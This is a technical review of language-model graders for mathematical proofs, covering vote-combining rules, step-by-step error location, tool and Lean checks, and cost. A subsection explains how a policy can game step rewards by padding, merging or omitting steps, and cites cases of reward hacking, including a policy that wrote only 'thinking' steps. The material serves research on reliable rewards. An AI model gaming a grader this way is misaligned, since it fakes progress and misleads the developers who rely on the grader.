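Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the best direct comparison of the two rules in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. (Yanxing Huang, who led this study, is not the Huang behind the GIMO prompt.) They took 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a fixed set of human-marked, model-written solutions to olympiad problems, and counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks. With more judgements per proof, results barely changed under majority voting but improved steadily under the any-reject rule.

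Their explanation is that finding an error is the hard part of grading, and the grader often finds it in only a minority of its judgements. A majority vote then discards those judgements. A mixture of flaws would also produce a flat curve for majority voting, since voting makes the grader more likely to catch the flaws it usually catches and less likely to catch those it usually misses.

Accuracy here is measured by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs a grader accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Both graders below are 2025 models.

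| Grader | One judgement | Any-reject, 12 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.52 | 0.77 |

These results also show that GPT-5-mini's false rejections are far from independent and fall repeatedly on the same proofs. A single judgement accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs. If the errors were independent, only 0.923¹² ≈ 38% of correct proofs would pass all twelve judgements, but a balanced F1 of 0.87 requires at least 77% to pass.

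The graders may have been right to reject some of those proofs. Huang and colleagues reviewed rejected proofs that the human markers had called correct, using a variant of their method that also splits each proof into parts. They sorted the graders' objections by whether the reported error was critical, minor or nonsense.

| Grader | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
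| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

On this count, half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections identified real errors that the human markers had missed, whereas nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's objections cited errors that did not exist. The reviewers were judging their own method, and they looked at no more than 20 cases per model. Still, the difference is large, and it matters to a developer who wants to save money by using a small grader. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained the most from the any-reject rule in the benchmark, but a policy trained with it as the grader would lose rewards for nonexistent errors.

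Huang and colleagues also used the rule to guide a search. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and revised them whenever any of twelve judgements reported an error. The total score rose from 13 to 17 out of 42, although the score on problem 5 fell from 6 to 4, but the search used ten times as many tokens. Six problems are too few for a firm conclusion, and the model was not being trained.

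### Combining marks out of 7

The mean is more useful when the grader gives marks instead of verdicts. Ma and colleagues ran their o3 grader five times on each proof in their fixed set and combined the marks in three ways. The ranking column gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the grader ranks each problem's proofs in the same order as the experts and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Marks from o3 | Mean absolute error | Within one mark of the experts | Ranking |
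|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, on average | 0.981 | 75.5% | 0.509 |
| Best single run | 0.944 | 77.1% | 0.540 |
| Mean of five | 0.940 | 69.7% | 0.578 |
| Median of five | 0.926 | 77.7% | 0.540 |
| Most common of five | 0.926 | 75.6% | 0.523 |

The median, which ProofGrader uses, is a sensible choice for reporting marks. The mean may be better for GRPO because it ranked proofs of the same problem best. One likely reason is that the mean can be fractional, so it separates proofs that would tie on a whole-number mark. However, each problem had only three proofs, and none of the differences is large.

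None of the three rules makes the grader stricter. Averaging runs can't change the average signed error, which was +0.018 for both single runs and their mean. This did no harm because o3, given a reference solution and marking scheme, happened to have almost no overall bias. A grader that over-marks by a point would still do so however many runs were averaged. Taking the minimum, which Ma and colleagues didn't test, would lower the marks. But it would also worsen the cases where their grader was already too harsh, which were about as common as those where it was too generous.

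### Checking the objections

The any-reject rule gives a mistaken objection the same power as a sound one. DeepSeek's rule for labelling proofs deals with this by checking the objections before they count. Shao and colleagues needed marks for large numbers of new proofs in order to retrain their grader, and generated them in three steps:

1. The grader analyses the proof n times. Each analysis lists any problems it finds and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
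2. For every analysis that reports a problem, a model makes m further assessments of whether the problem exists and justifies the score. The analysis is valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem survives in any analysis, it gets 1. Otherwise it goes to a human expert or out of the dataset.

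If eight analyses score a proof 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the minimum rule gives it a 0. DeepSeek's rule instead sets the proof aside if the second check finds that the fatal error behind the 0 is imaginary but confirms the gaps behind both scores of 0.5. In that case, no valid analysis supports a label of 0, and the confirmed gaps rule out a label of 1.

Shao and colleagues don't give values for n, m and k, but the earlier example shows why the second check limits false rejections. Suppose five judgements have independent errors, three assessments check each objection, and one confirmed objection is enough to fail the proof. If an assessment confirms a real error 90% of the time and an imaginary one 20% of the time (both rates are invented), a majority of three confirms 97% of real errors and 10% of imaginary ones. The share of correct proofs accepted then rises from 86% to 98%, while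 the share of flawed proofs caught falls only from 92% to about 91%.

The method relies on an objection being easier to check than to find, since the objection identifies the step to examine. Shao and colleagues observed this in practice. They also trained a model to assess the grader's analyses, using experts' ratings of those analyses, because a grader rewarded only for the right score could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof a low score for an invented reason. When they added the assessor's rating to the grader's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. They measured this improvement with the same assessor, so it isn't independent evidence.

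Majority voting works better in the second step than in the first because a competent assessor is right about a particular objection more than half the time. But the second step can only remove objections, so it cannot catch a flaw that all n analyses missed.

Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one of several judgements often found the mistake in a proof, so they had the model compare its judgements and choose the best one. On the 204 competition proofs, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's precision from 46% to 54% but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 99% to 91%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, precision rose from 23% to 31% and acceptance of correct proofs fell from almost 100% to 94%. The procedure gave no benefit when the task was to pick the best of several proofs.

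### Arguing for each mark

MABGrader, which Ospanov and colleagues published in October 2026, makes the model consider every possible mark from 0 to 7. It treats each mark as a slot machine in a *multi-armed bandit* problem, where a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between machines with unknown payouts.

The model first writes a case for each of the eight marks. The same model, under a different prompt, then acts as a judge and rates how fair a mark is on a scale from 1 to 5, which the algorithm rescales to between 0 and 1. It rates every mark once. After that, the algorithm chooses the mark g with the highest value of

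average rating of g + c√(2 ln t / N),

where t is the round, N is the number of times the judge has rated g, and c is 0.25 in the main experiments. The second term favours marks with few ratings, so a single lucky rating can't settle the result. Suppose the first ratings give 1.0 to a mark of 5 and 0.75 to a mark of 3. The judge looks at the 5 again and now gives it 0.5. Its average falls to 0.75 and its bonus shrinks to 0.38, whereas the 3 has the same average and a bonus of 0.54, so the judge returns to the 3.

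Ospanov and colleagues used their 48 hand-made flawed solutions to compare this with a majority vote over 16 runs of ProofGrader's prompt. Each cell shows agreement with the experts (quadratic weighted kappa), then the average signed error.

| Model | Majority of 16 | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66, −0.71 | 0.66, −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27, +2.21 | 0.35, +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46, +1.33 | 0.63, +0.34 |
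| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41, +1.89 | 0.57, −0.98 |

The method improved agreement considerably for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3.5-27B, but not at all for the model that already graded best. It also removed most of the upward bias in the three lenient models' marks, which would matter in training. Kimi-K2.5's marks are still poor despite an average error near zero, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

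The comparison somewhat favours MABGrader. Ospanov and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated runs nearly identical, and they note that this kept the benefit of multiple samples small. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 to get varied judgements. Sixteen varied judgements might have been a stronger baseline, and Ospanov and colleagues didn't try the any-reject rule. MABGrader also needs both a reference solution and a marking scheme. It is unclear how well it would resist exploitation by a policy in training, which could learn to write flawed proofs that make it easy to argue for a 7.

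### Calls per proof, and use as a reward

The next table gives the number of model calls each method needs. The last column gives the number for a batch of 1,024 proofs, the size used to train QED-Nano.

| Method | Calls per proof | Calls per batch |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 1 | 1,024 |
| ProofGrader, median | 5 | 5,120 |
| Any-reject, as tested on IMO-GradingBench | 12 | 12,288 |
| Majority of 16 | 16 | 16,384 |
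| MABGrader, 8 arguments and 16 ratings | at least 24 | at least 24,576 |
| DeepSeek's labelling rule | n, plus m for each analysis that reports a problem | varies |

Huang and colleagues found that twelve GPT-5-mini judgements cost about 7 cents per proof, compared with 0.6 cents for one. A batch of 1,024 proofs would cost $73 instead of $6, and a thousand batches would cost about $73,000. The time per proof rose from 6 to 79 seconds. Splitting the proof into parts gave similar accuracy for roughly a quarter of the cost.

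The any-reject rule can take fewer calls than the table shows, because the grader can stop at the first rejection. If each judgement has a 40% chance of catching a flaw and the limit is five judgements, a flawed proof needs 2.3 calls on average and a correct one 4.7. When 95% of the proofs are flawed, the overall average is about 2.4. But the judgements have to run one after another, which can delay training. Panels that only monitor training need less compute, since they can judge a small sample of the proofs.

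None of these tests used a combined judgement to reward a model that writes proofs. Huang and colleagues suggest using their method in training but tested it only on fixed sets and in search. During search, Shao and colleagues ranked proofs by their average score over 64 analyses and stopped early when a proof passed all 64. In training, they rewarded each proof with the score from a single grader.

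Their labelling rule influenced that reward indirectly. In the last two rounds of training it replaced human markers entirely, and the grader trained on its labels then scored the policy's proofs. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures. Labelling a proof this way takes many calls, but scoring a proof during the policy's training takes only one. The arrangement can also make blind spots permanent, because when every analysis misses a flaw, the rule labels the proof 1 and retraining teaches the grader to accept it.

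## Checking proofs step by step and locating the first error

The second check in DeepSeek's labelling rule, where a model assesses each objection to a proof, is easiest when the objection points to a definite place. A grader that works step by step has to name a place whenever it rejects a proof. The procedure has four parts:

1. Split the proof into steps, ideally with one inference or short calculation in each.
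2. Judge the steps in order. For each one, assume that the earlier steps hold and ask whether this step follows from them with enough justification.
3. Report the earliest step that fails, or report that every step passes. This is *first-error localization*.
4. Turn the report into a reward. The simplest rule gives 1 if every step passes and 0 otherwise. Other rules reward the steps separately.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for locating the first error in a solution. One of its problems asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. A small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correctly reduced cos 568° to cos 208°. It then used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°), which equals cos 28°. Using that identity was the first error, and the correct answer is 152.

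Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, found this error and tested the claim at θ = 30°. The cosine of 30° is √3/2 but the cosine of 150° is −√3/2, so the claim is false. Anyone can confirm this without solving the problem. If the grader had only reported "incorrect", a second model would have had to regrade the whole solution to check the verdict. However, locating the error only makes rejections easier to check. An acceptance doesn't identify a step to examine, so false acceptances, which are the errors that a policy exploits, are no easier to check.

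The first error matters more than later ones because it changes what "correct" means for every step that depends on it. In the example, the step after the false claim correctly states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, but this no longer helps to answer the question. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct.

Some systems go further and count every step after the first error as wrong. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) does this but notes that the assumption may not match real reasoning. The assumption fails for a proof by cases, where a mistake in the first case does not invalidate the second. The GIMO prompt handles this better by instructing the grader to skip whatever relies on the error but keep checking independent parts.

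### ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

Locating an error is hard for people too. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, and for each one at least three experts had to agree on the location of the first error or that there was none. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. On the hardest of the four problem sets, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the correct solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones.

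A model's ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions it accepts and the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first wrong step. OpenAI's o1-mini already scored 87.9 out of 100 in December 2024. But most of the problems ask for a final answer rather than a proof, and the solutions came from models that are weak by current standards.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to earlier benchmarks for step-by-step checking. It contains 200 of the responses that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. A step fails if it contains a mistake, depends on an earlier one, or relies on a result that the response hasn't justified.

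Scores were much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5.

The first column of numbers below gives the published score when the model is prompted to find the first error directly. The other columns give results when it is prompted to judge every step. Pandit and colleagues report combined scores for the step-by-step prompt, and the separate percentages are calculated from those.

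| Grader (2025 or earlier) | First-error score | Correct responses accepted | Flawed responses rejected | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 81% | 91% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.6 | 88% | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3 | 90% | 77% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.5 | 88% | 59% | 32% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 98% | 47% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 98% | 16% | 4% |

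The weakest graders pass nearly everything. The stronger ones often reject a flawed response without finding where it first goes wrong. GPT-OSS-20B rejected 77% of the flawed responses but located the first error in only 42%, so nearly half of its justified rejections named another step. Even GPT-5 named another step in more than a quarter of its own. Naming another step does no harm if the reward depends only on the verdict, but it does if the developer wants to penalize the faulty step.

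Asking models to judge every step raised GPT-5's first-error score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the longer task makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps well.

Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high also improved its score for labelling individual steps, from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort attempts barely changed the score. Qu and colleagues had found little benefit from more effort when the same model gave marks out of 7, so the benefit may depend on how much detail the grader has to produce.

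### The cost of requiring every step to pass

A proof is only as good as its worst step, so it seems natural to reject a proof when any step fails. But this gives the grader a chance of a false alarm at every step. If it wrongly rejects each sound step with probability ε, independently of the others, a correct proof of n steps passes with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 60 steps |
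|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 16% |

When proofs have 30 steps, a grader that wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps rejects about a quarter of correct proofs, and one that wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps rejects more than half. To accept 95% of correct proofs, the grader could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 600. Real false alarms probably cluster on particular proofs, which would make the loss smaller than the formula predicts.

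False alarms also cause the grader to name the wrong step as the first error. Suppose a 30-step proof has one flaw, at step 15, which the grader catches 60% of the time, and the false-alarm rate is 3% per correct step. The grader rejects the proof 83% of the time. But to name step 15 as the first error, it must raise no false alarm in the first 14 steps and then catch the flaw. The probability of this is 0.97¹⁴ × 0.6 ≈ 0.39, so more than half of the rejections name the wrong step, even though the proof should be rejected.

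### Two tests of splitting the proof

In the NVIDIA study, Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B insert separators between the steps of a proof. They then prompted it again for each step, with that step highlighted, and accepted the proof only if every step passed. On the 429 proofs from Ma and colleagues' dataset, precision rose from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 79% to 36%, and overall accuracy fell from 89% to 85%.

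About 22% of these proofs are correct, so the share of flawed proofs accepted fell from roughly 8% to 1%. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed proofs, which determines the speed of learning if error rates are constant, fell from 71 points to 35. The strict GIMO prompt had a similar effect on the same grader without any splitting. As the table above shows, a false-alarm rate of only about 3% per step would be enough to lower the acceptance rate for correct proofs to 36% at 30 steps per proof.

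Huang and colleagues got a better result by splitting less. Besides repeated judgement of the whole proof, they tested two other methods that use the any-reject rule:

- *Vertical* checking cuts the proof into chunks of at most a fixed number of lines and has the grader concentrate on one chunk at a time.
- *Progressive* checking starts with the whole proof. If it passes, the grader checks each half, then each quarter, down to a minimum size.

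A progressive check stops early when it finds an obvious error, so only proofs that pass the first reading get the checks that take more compute. Three rounds need at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, however many steps the proof has. The next table compares this version with a single judgement by GPT-5-mini on the 300 human-marked proofs from IMO-GradingBench.

| GPT-5-mini | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
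|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 92.3% | about 68% | 0.780 |
| Progressive, three rounds | 85.7% | 84.2% | 0.849 |

Progressive checking cut the share of flawed proofs accepted from about 32% to 16%, but it also lowered the acceptance rate for correct proofs by 7 percentage points. If these rates carried over to training with a policy that writes correct proofs 5% of the time, the share of accepted proofs that are correct would rise from 13% to 22%, which is still low. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed proofs would widen from 60 points to 70, so stricter checking would also speed up learning in this case.

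Only part of the improvement comes from splitting. Twelve judgements of the whole proof under the any-reject rule reached 0.87 on the same set, though they used more compute. Splitting gets more support from the search on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 22 out of 42 with progressive checks and 17 with repeated whole-proof checks. The progressive checks also used a quarter fewer tokens. Most of the difference in score came from problem 1, which rose from 2 to 6.

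Some of the drop in acceptance may also come from justified rejections. The rejected proofs that Huang and colleagues reviewed, described in the previous section, came from progressive checking. If half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections were justified, as that review suggests, its acceptance of truly correct proofs would be about 92% instead of 85.7%. Qwen3-30B-A3B's drop came mostly from rejecting correct proofs.

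The two studies probably got different results mainly because their graders initially missed different shares of the flaws. GPT-OSS-120B already rejected about 92% of the flawed proofs in NVIDIA's set after one reading of the whole proof, so checking each step could catch few more and mostly added false alarms. GPT-5-mini missed about a third of the flaws in its set, and a few closer readings caught half of those. The choice of measure doesn't explain the difference, because NVIDIA's step-based judge would still have fallen from about 0.85 to 0.53 on Huang and colleagues' balanced F1. But the sets, prompts and pass marks also differed, and nobody has run both methods with the same grader on the same proofs.

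Comparing methods at the same rate of false rejection would be fairer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) does this for GPT-OSS-120B on Hard2Verify. With at most 5% of correct solutions rejected, a single judgement caught 54% of the flawed ones and voting caught 69%. The paper's own method, OSVerify, which includes a component for validating errors, caught 85%. On a second set, FirstProof-Eval, it caught only 58% under the same limit. These figures measure how many flawed solutions were rejected, not whether the errors were located correctly.

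### How a policy can game step rewards

Grading a proof only as a whole gives a failed attempt no credit for the part that is sound. Rewarding steps separately gives that credit, but it also lets the policy earn reward through how it arranges a proof as well as what it proves.

Much of the work on step rewards uses *process reward models*, which are trained to score each step of a solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses such scores to locate the first error, reporting the first step that scores below 0.5. To get one score for a whole solution, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores for some models and takes the minimum for others. A developer could also add or average the step scores.

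The scores in the next table are invented. A sound step scores 0.9, a flawed step scores 0.1, and a harmless restatement of the problem scores 1.0.

| Proof | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 6 steps | 5.4 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| One of the 6 steps flawed | 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| The same, plus 10 restatements | 14.6 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Flawed step merged with a sound one, scoring 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

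Padding the flawed proof with safe steps makes it score higher than the correct one under the sum and, narrowly, under the mean. In this example, padding doesn't help it under the product or the minimum.

There is evidence from training, though not from proof grading, that a policy can exploit summed step rewards. *Stop Summation* (2025) trained a policy on reasoning problems with rewards from a process reward model. When the algorithm summed the step rewards, the policy learned to write only "thinking" steps, because they scored well, and never solved the problem. When the algorithm used the minimum instead, training made every step of an incorrect solution less likely, with the largest reduction at the first incorrect step. Using the minimum also keeps the total within the range of a single step's reward, whereas a sum grows with the number of steps.

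*Reasoning without Regret* (2025) addresses the same worry by deriving a limit on step rewards. Suppose each extra step earns r, and the algorithm discounts a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. A policy that never finishes collects r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ). Finishing is better only if this total is less than the value of a finished solution. If that value is 1 and γ is 0.99, each step must earn less than 0.01. The paper also reports that DeepSeek saw reward hacking in earlier experiments with step rewards, so it switched to rewarding only the outcome.

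*Merging* is harder to prevent. In the last row of the table, which assumes that a grader is less sure about a flaw inside a long step, even the minimum rises. Requiring every step to pass also encourages merging. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per step, a correct proof written in 30 steps passes 40% of the time, while the same proof in 10 longer steps passes 74% of the time if the rate per step doesn't change. So the policy gains from writing fewer, denser steps even when its proofs are correct, and those steps are harder to check.

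A policy can also produce a flawed proof by omitting a necessary step. In a Hard2Verify response to a problem from the 2024 olympiad shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 divided the argument into cases but left one out, and the grader, Seed-OSS-36B, passed the step. In another response, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as an identity between polynomials, which the same grader also accepted. Neither model was being trained against the grader, so these are ordinary mistakes, but a policy rewarded for each written step has no reason to add the missing ones.

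It should help if the policy doesn't decide how its proof is split into steps. Zheng and colleagues found that models' own line breaks gave steps of very uneven size, so they had another model divide every solution again before the experts saw it. They had to check its output because it occasionally changed the content. Huang and colleagues' vertical method counts lines, so a policy trained against it might learn to write longer lines. To catch missing cases, the grader needs a separate check that the steps together prove the statement. Progressive checking includes a rough version of this check, because it begins with the whole proof.

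Step labels can also be unreliable. Some process reward models learn from estimates of how often a step leads to the right final answer. Zheng and colleagues looked at solutions with the right final answer and found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest set. With such labels, many bad steps on hard problems would therefore count as good. Most proof problems also have no final answer from which to estimate the labels.

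### Credit around the first error in Lean

The clearest training result for first-error rewards comes from formal proofs, where a program finds the errors. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language as a series of commands called tactics. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used its error reports to reward each tactic:

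- If the whole proof passes, every tactic earns 1.
- If the proof fails, each tactic before the first error earns −0.05.
- The tactic with the first error, and every tactic after it, earns −0.1.

The method subtracts the group's average success rate from each tactic's reward and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token usually names the command, so it determines what kind of step follows.

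Suppose one proof in a group of four passes. A failed proof has the usual advantage of −0.58 on all its tokens. The average success rate is 0.25, so the first token of a sound tactic before the error gets a further −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, for a total of −0.88. From the error onwards, the total is −0.93. The sound beginning of a failed proof is therefore still penalized, though slightly less than the rest. If all four proofs fail, the usual advantage is zero and the extra terms are −0.05 and −0.1, so the policy gets a training signal from a group that would otherwise provide none.

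All credit in a failed proof is negative, so padding one with extra tactics doesn't increase its reward. A useless tactic in a successful proof still receives the full credit of 1, but Kim and Yun report that proofs stayed about the same length during training.

The study trained STP-Lean, a model with 7 billion parameters, and measured what percentage of two sets of formal problems it solved within 32 or 64 attempts.

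| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 / 64 | ProofNet, 32 / 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.9 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 19.1 |
| Whole proof only | 55.7 / 57.9 | 17.4 / 19.0 |
| Whole proof and tactics, later tactics judged separately | 56.4 / 58.2 | 17.4 / 18.3 |
| Whole proof and tactics, all tactics after the first error penalized | 57.1 / 59.2 | 18.6 / 19.0 |

Adding tactic rewards to the whole-proof reward raised scores by 0 to 1.4 points. Extending the penalty to everything after the first error added about one point to the final score, roughly the size of the variation between runs. Rewarding tactics alone scored 56.8 on MiniF2F with 64 attempts, worse than combining the two rewards, so the whole-proof reward is still needed to define the goal.

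A grader of ordinary-language proofs would have trouble matching these modest gains, because Lean's error reports are far more reliable than a language model's. If the grader located errors only as accurately as GPT-OSS-20B does on Hard2Verify, it would name the wrong step as the first error in nearly half of its justified rejections. If it named a step too early, training would penalize valid reasoning as if it were the mistake, and if it named one too late, the real mistake would get the lighter penalty. Until graders locate errors much more accurately, it is safer to use the named step to check the rejection and to base the reward on the verdict for the whole proof.

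## Adding computation and formal checks to the grader

A grader of ordinary-language proofs can get part of Lean's reliability by using a program to check individual claims, though what the program can establish depends on the claim.

| Claim in the proof | Tool | What the tool can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 210 × 15 = 3,150 | exact arithmetic | true or false |
| (a + b)³ = a³ + b³ + 3ab(a + b) | computer algebra, which expands both sides | true or false |
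| The statement holds for n = 1 to 6 | a loop over the six cases | true or false |
| An inequality holds for all positive x and y | a search for counterexamples | false, if the search finds one |
| This line follows from the previous two | Lean, after translation | true or false, if a prover finds a proof or a disproof |
| "These cases cover everything", "the other case is similar" | usually none | nothing |

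Programs are especially good at checking algebraic identities. The Hard2Verify response that a grader wrongly passed treated two polynomials as identical. When a solution writes out both polynomials, a program can expand them and compare the results.

### From a sentence to a result

Checking a claim takes four steps:

1. Extract the claim, together with every assumption in force at that point of the proof.
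2. Translate it into a program or a formal statement.
3. Run the check, looking for a disproof as well as a proof.
4. Return *verified*, *refuted* or *not checkable*, along with the evidence.

The earlier marking scheme included a false bound on the number of divisors of n, d(n) ≤ √n for every n. A program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on refutes it at n = 2.

A translation error can make a correct proof fail. In the same example, the bound holds for every n above 1,260, so a careful proof might include it only for large n. If the translation drops "for large n", the program refutes a stronger claim than the one in the proof.

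A genuine refutation doesn't determine the score either, since this mistake loses only one mark. The language model still has to assess how much of the proof depends on the refuted claim.

The search will never find a counterexample to the true bound in that problem, d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1. But it can check only finitely many values of m, so the right result is "not checkable", perhaps with a note that it found no counterexample below some limit.

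### What 200 random points can refute

For an inequality over the real numbers, the program can test random points. Suppose a proof claims that x² + 0.2499 ≥ x for all x between 0 and 1. The difference between the two sides is (x − 0.5)² − 0.0001, which is negative when x lies between 0.49 and 0.51. The claim therefore fails at 2% of points, and the chance that 200 random points include at least one failure is

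1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

If the claim is instead x² + 0.25 > x, it fails only at x = 0.5, where the two sides are equal, and random sampling will almost never choose that point.

| Share of points where the claim fails | Refuted by 200 points | Refuted by 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 63% |
| Isolated points only | almost never | almost never |

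Testing more points helps find small regions where an inequality fails, but not isolated points. Finding those requires a directed search that tries cases where equality is likely, such as setting all variables equal, putting a variable at the end of its range, or using small whole numbers. The program can also minimize the difference between the two sides and test the minimum exactly.

The percentages in the table also hold only if the sampling covers the right range. A claim about all positive x that fails only above 1,000 will pass every test that samples x between 0 and 10.

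Programs often allow a small tolerance because floating-point arithmetic is inexact, but the tolerance can also hide real failures. In the first example, the inequality never fails by more than 0.0001, so a tolerance of 0.001 would make the program accept it at all 200 points. Computing with exact fractions avoids this, at least for polynomials.

### A calculation judge on IneqMath

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents a grader in which one part uses a tool. The paper's benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 olympiad-level test problems that ask for the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions. A solution must pass five language-model judges, one that checks the final answer and four that each look for a particular flaw in the reasoning.

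Only the calculation judge uses code. A language model extracts the numerical expressions from the solution and converts them into Python code, which evaluates them to within a small tolerance. The table shows how well the four reasoning judges agreed with human labels on 80 solutions. The last column gives the average share of solutions to the test problems that failed each judge, across 29 models from 2025 and earlier.

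| Flaw the judge looks for | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Solutions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conclusion from a few examples | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 59.7% |
| Missing or unjustified step | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 85.0% |
| Rough decimal in place of an exact value | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 26.9% |
| Miscalculation | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 6.8% |

The judge with the tool did worst. Based on its scores, it passed about 47 of the 48 solutions with correct arithmetic, but also 22 of the 32 with a miscalculation. It probably missed these errors because of the extraction rather than Python itself, since Python never evaluates an expression that the language model leaves out.

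The 6.8% comes from the same judge, so the true rate of miscalculation may be higher. But missing steps were far more common, and arithmetic checks can't find them. Splitting the work among specialized judges seems to have helped more than the code did. A single general-purpose judge told to look for all these flaws agreed poorly with the human labels.

### Translating single steps into Lean

Lean can express much more than arithmetic, including "if and only if" claims and statements about every integer. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, describe a system that turns each step of a solution into a small Lean theorem, with the earlier facts as hypotheses and the new claim as the goal. GPT-4o writes the theorem and a prover model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states:

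- It needs no verification, for example because it only repeats or summarizes.
- The translation failed.
- The translation succeeded and the prover found a proof.
- The translation succeeded but the prover found no proof.

Liu and colleagues ran this on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (71%) were translated into valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81% of those. The paper gives the first percentage as 72.2%, which doesn't match its counts.

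Failure to find a proof was weak evidence of an error. Of the steps the prover proved, 56.7% belonged to solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of those it couldn't prove. Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject a solution for an unproved step. Instead, a small neural network scores the sequence of states, and they multiply that score by the score from an ordinary process reward model.

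In picking the best of five Llama 3.1 solutions to MATH problems, the process reward model alone reached 58.1% accuracy, the Lean-based score alone 55.1%, and the two combined 60.0%. The gain of about two points over the process reward model is modest, and accuracy was judged only by final answers.

Safe can't distinguish a false step from a true one that is too hard for the prover. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the prover attempt the claim and its negation at the same time, which yields a proof, a disproof or neither. It also checks the translation into Lean before using it. A model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and a language model judges whether the result means the same as the original step. If it doesn't, the system tries again, up to four times.

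| | Safe | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Translated steps that the prover proved | 81% | 87% on MATH, 76% on AIME |
| Faithful translations | 81%, according to GPT-4o-mini | 86% on MATH, 80% on AIME, according to human experts |
| Use in the tests | picking the best of five solutions | guiding a model while it solves a problem |

With HERMES, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a harder American competition, rose from 50% to 70%. This is evidence that the verification results are informative to a model using them to find the right answer. A policy trained on those results has a different incentive, because it gains reward whenever a false step is marked as verified.

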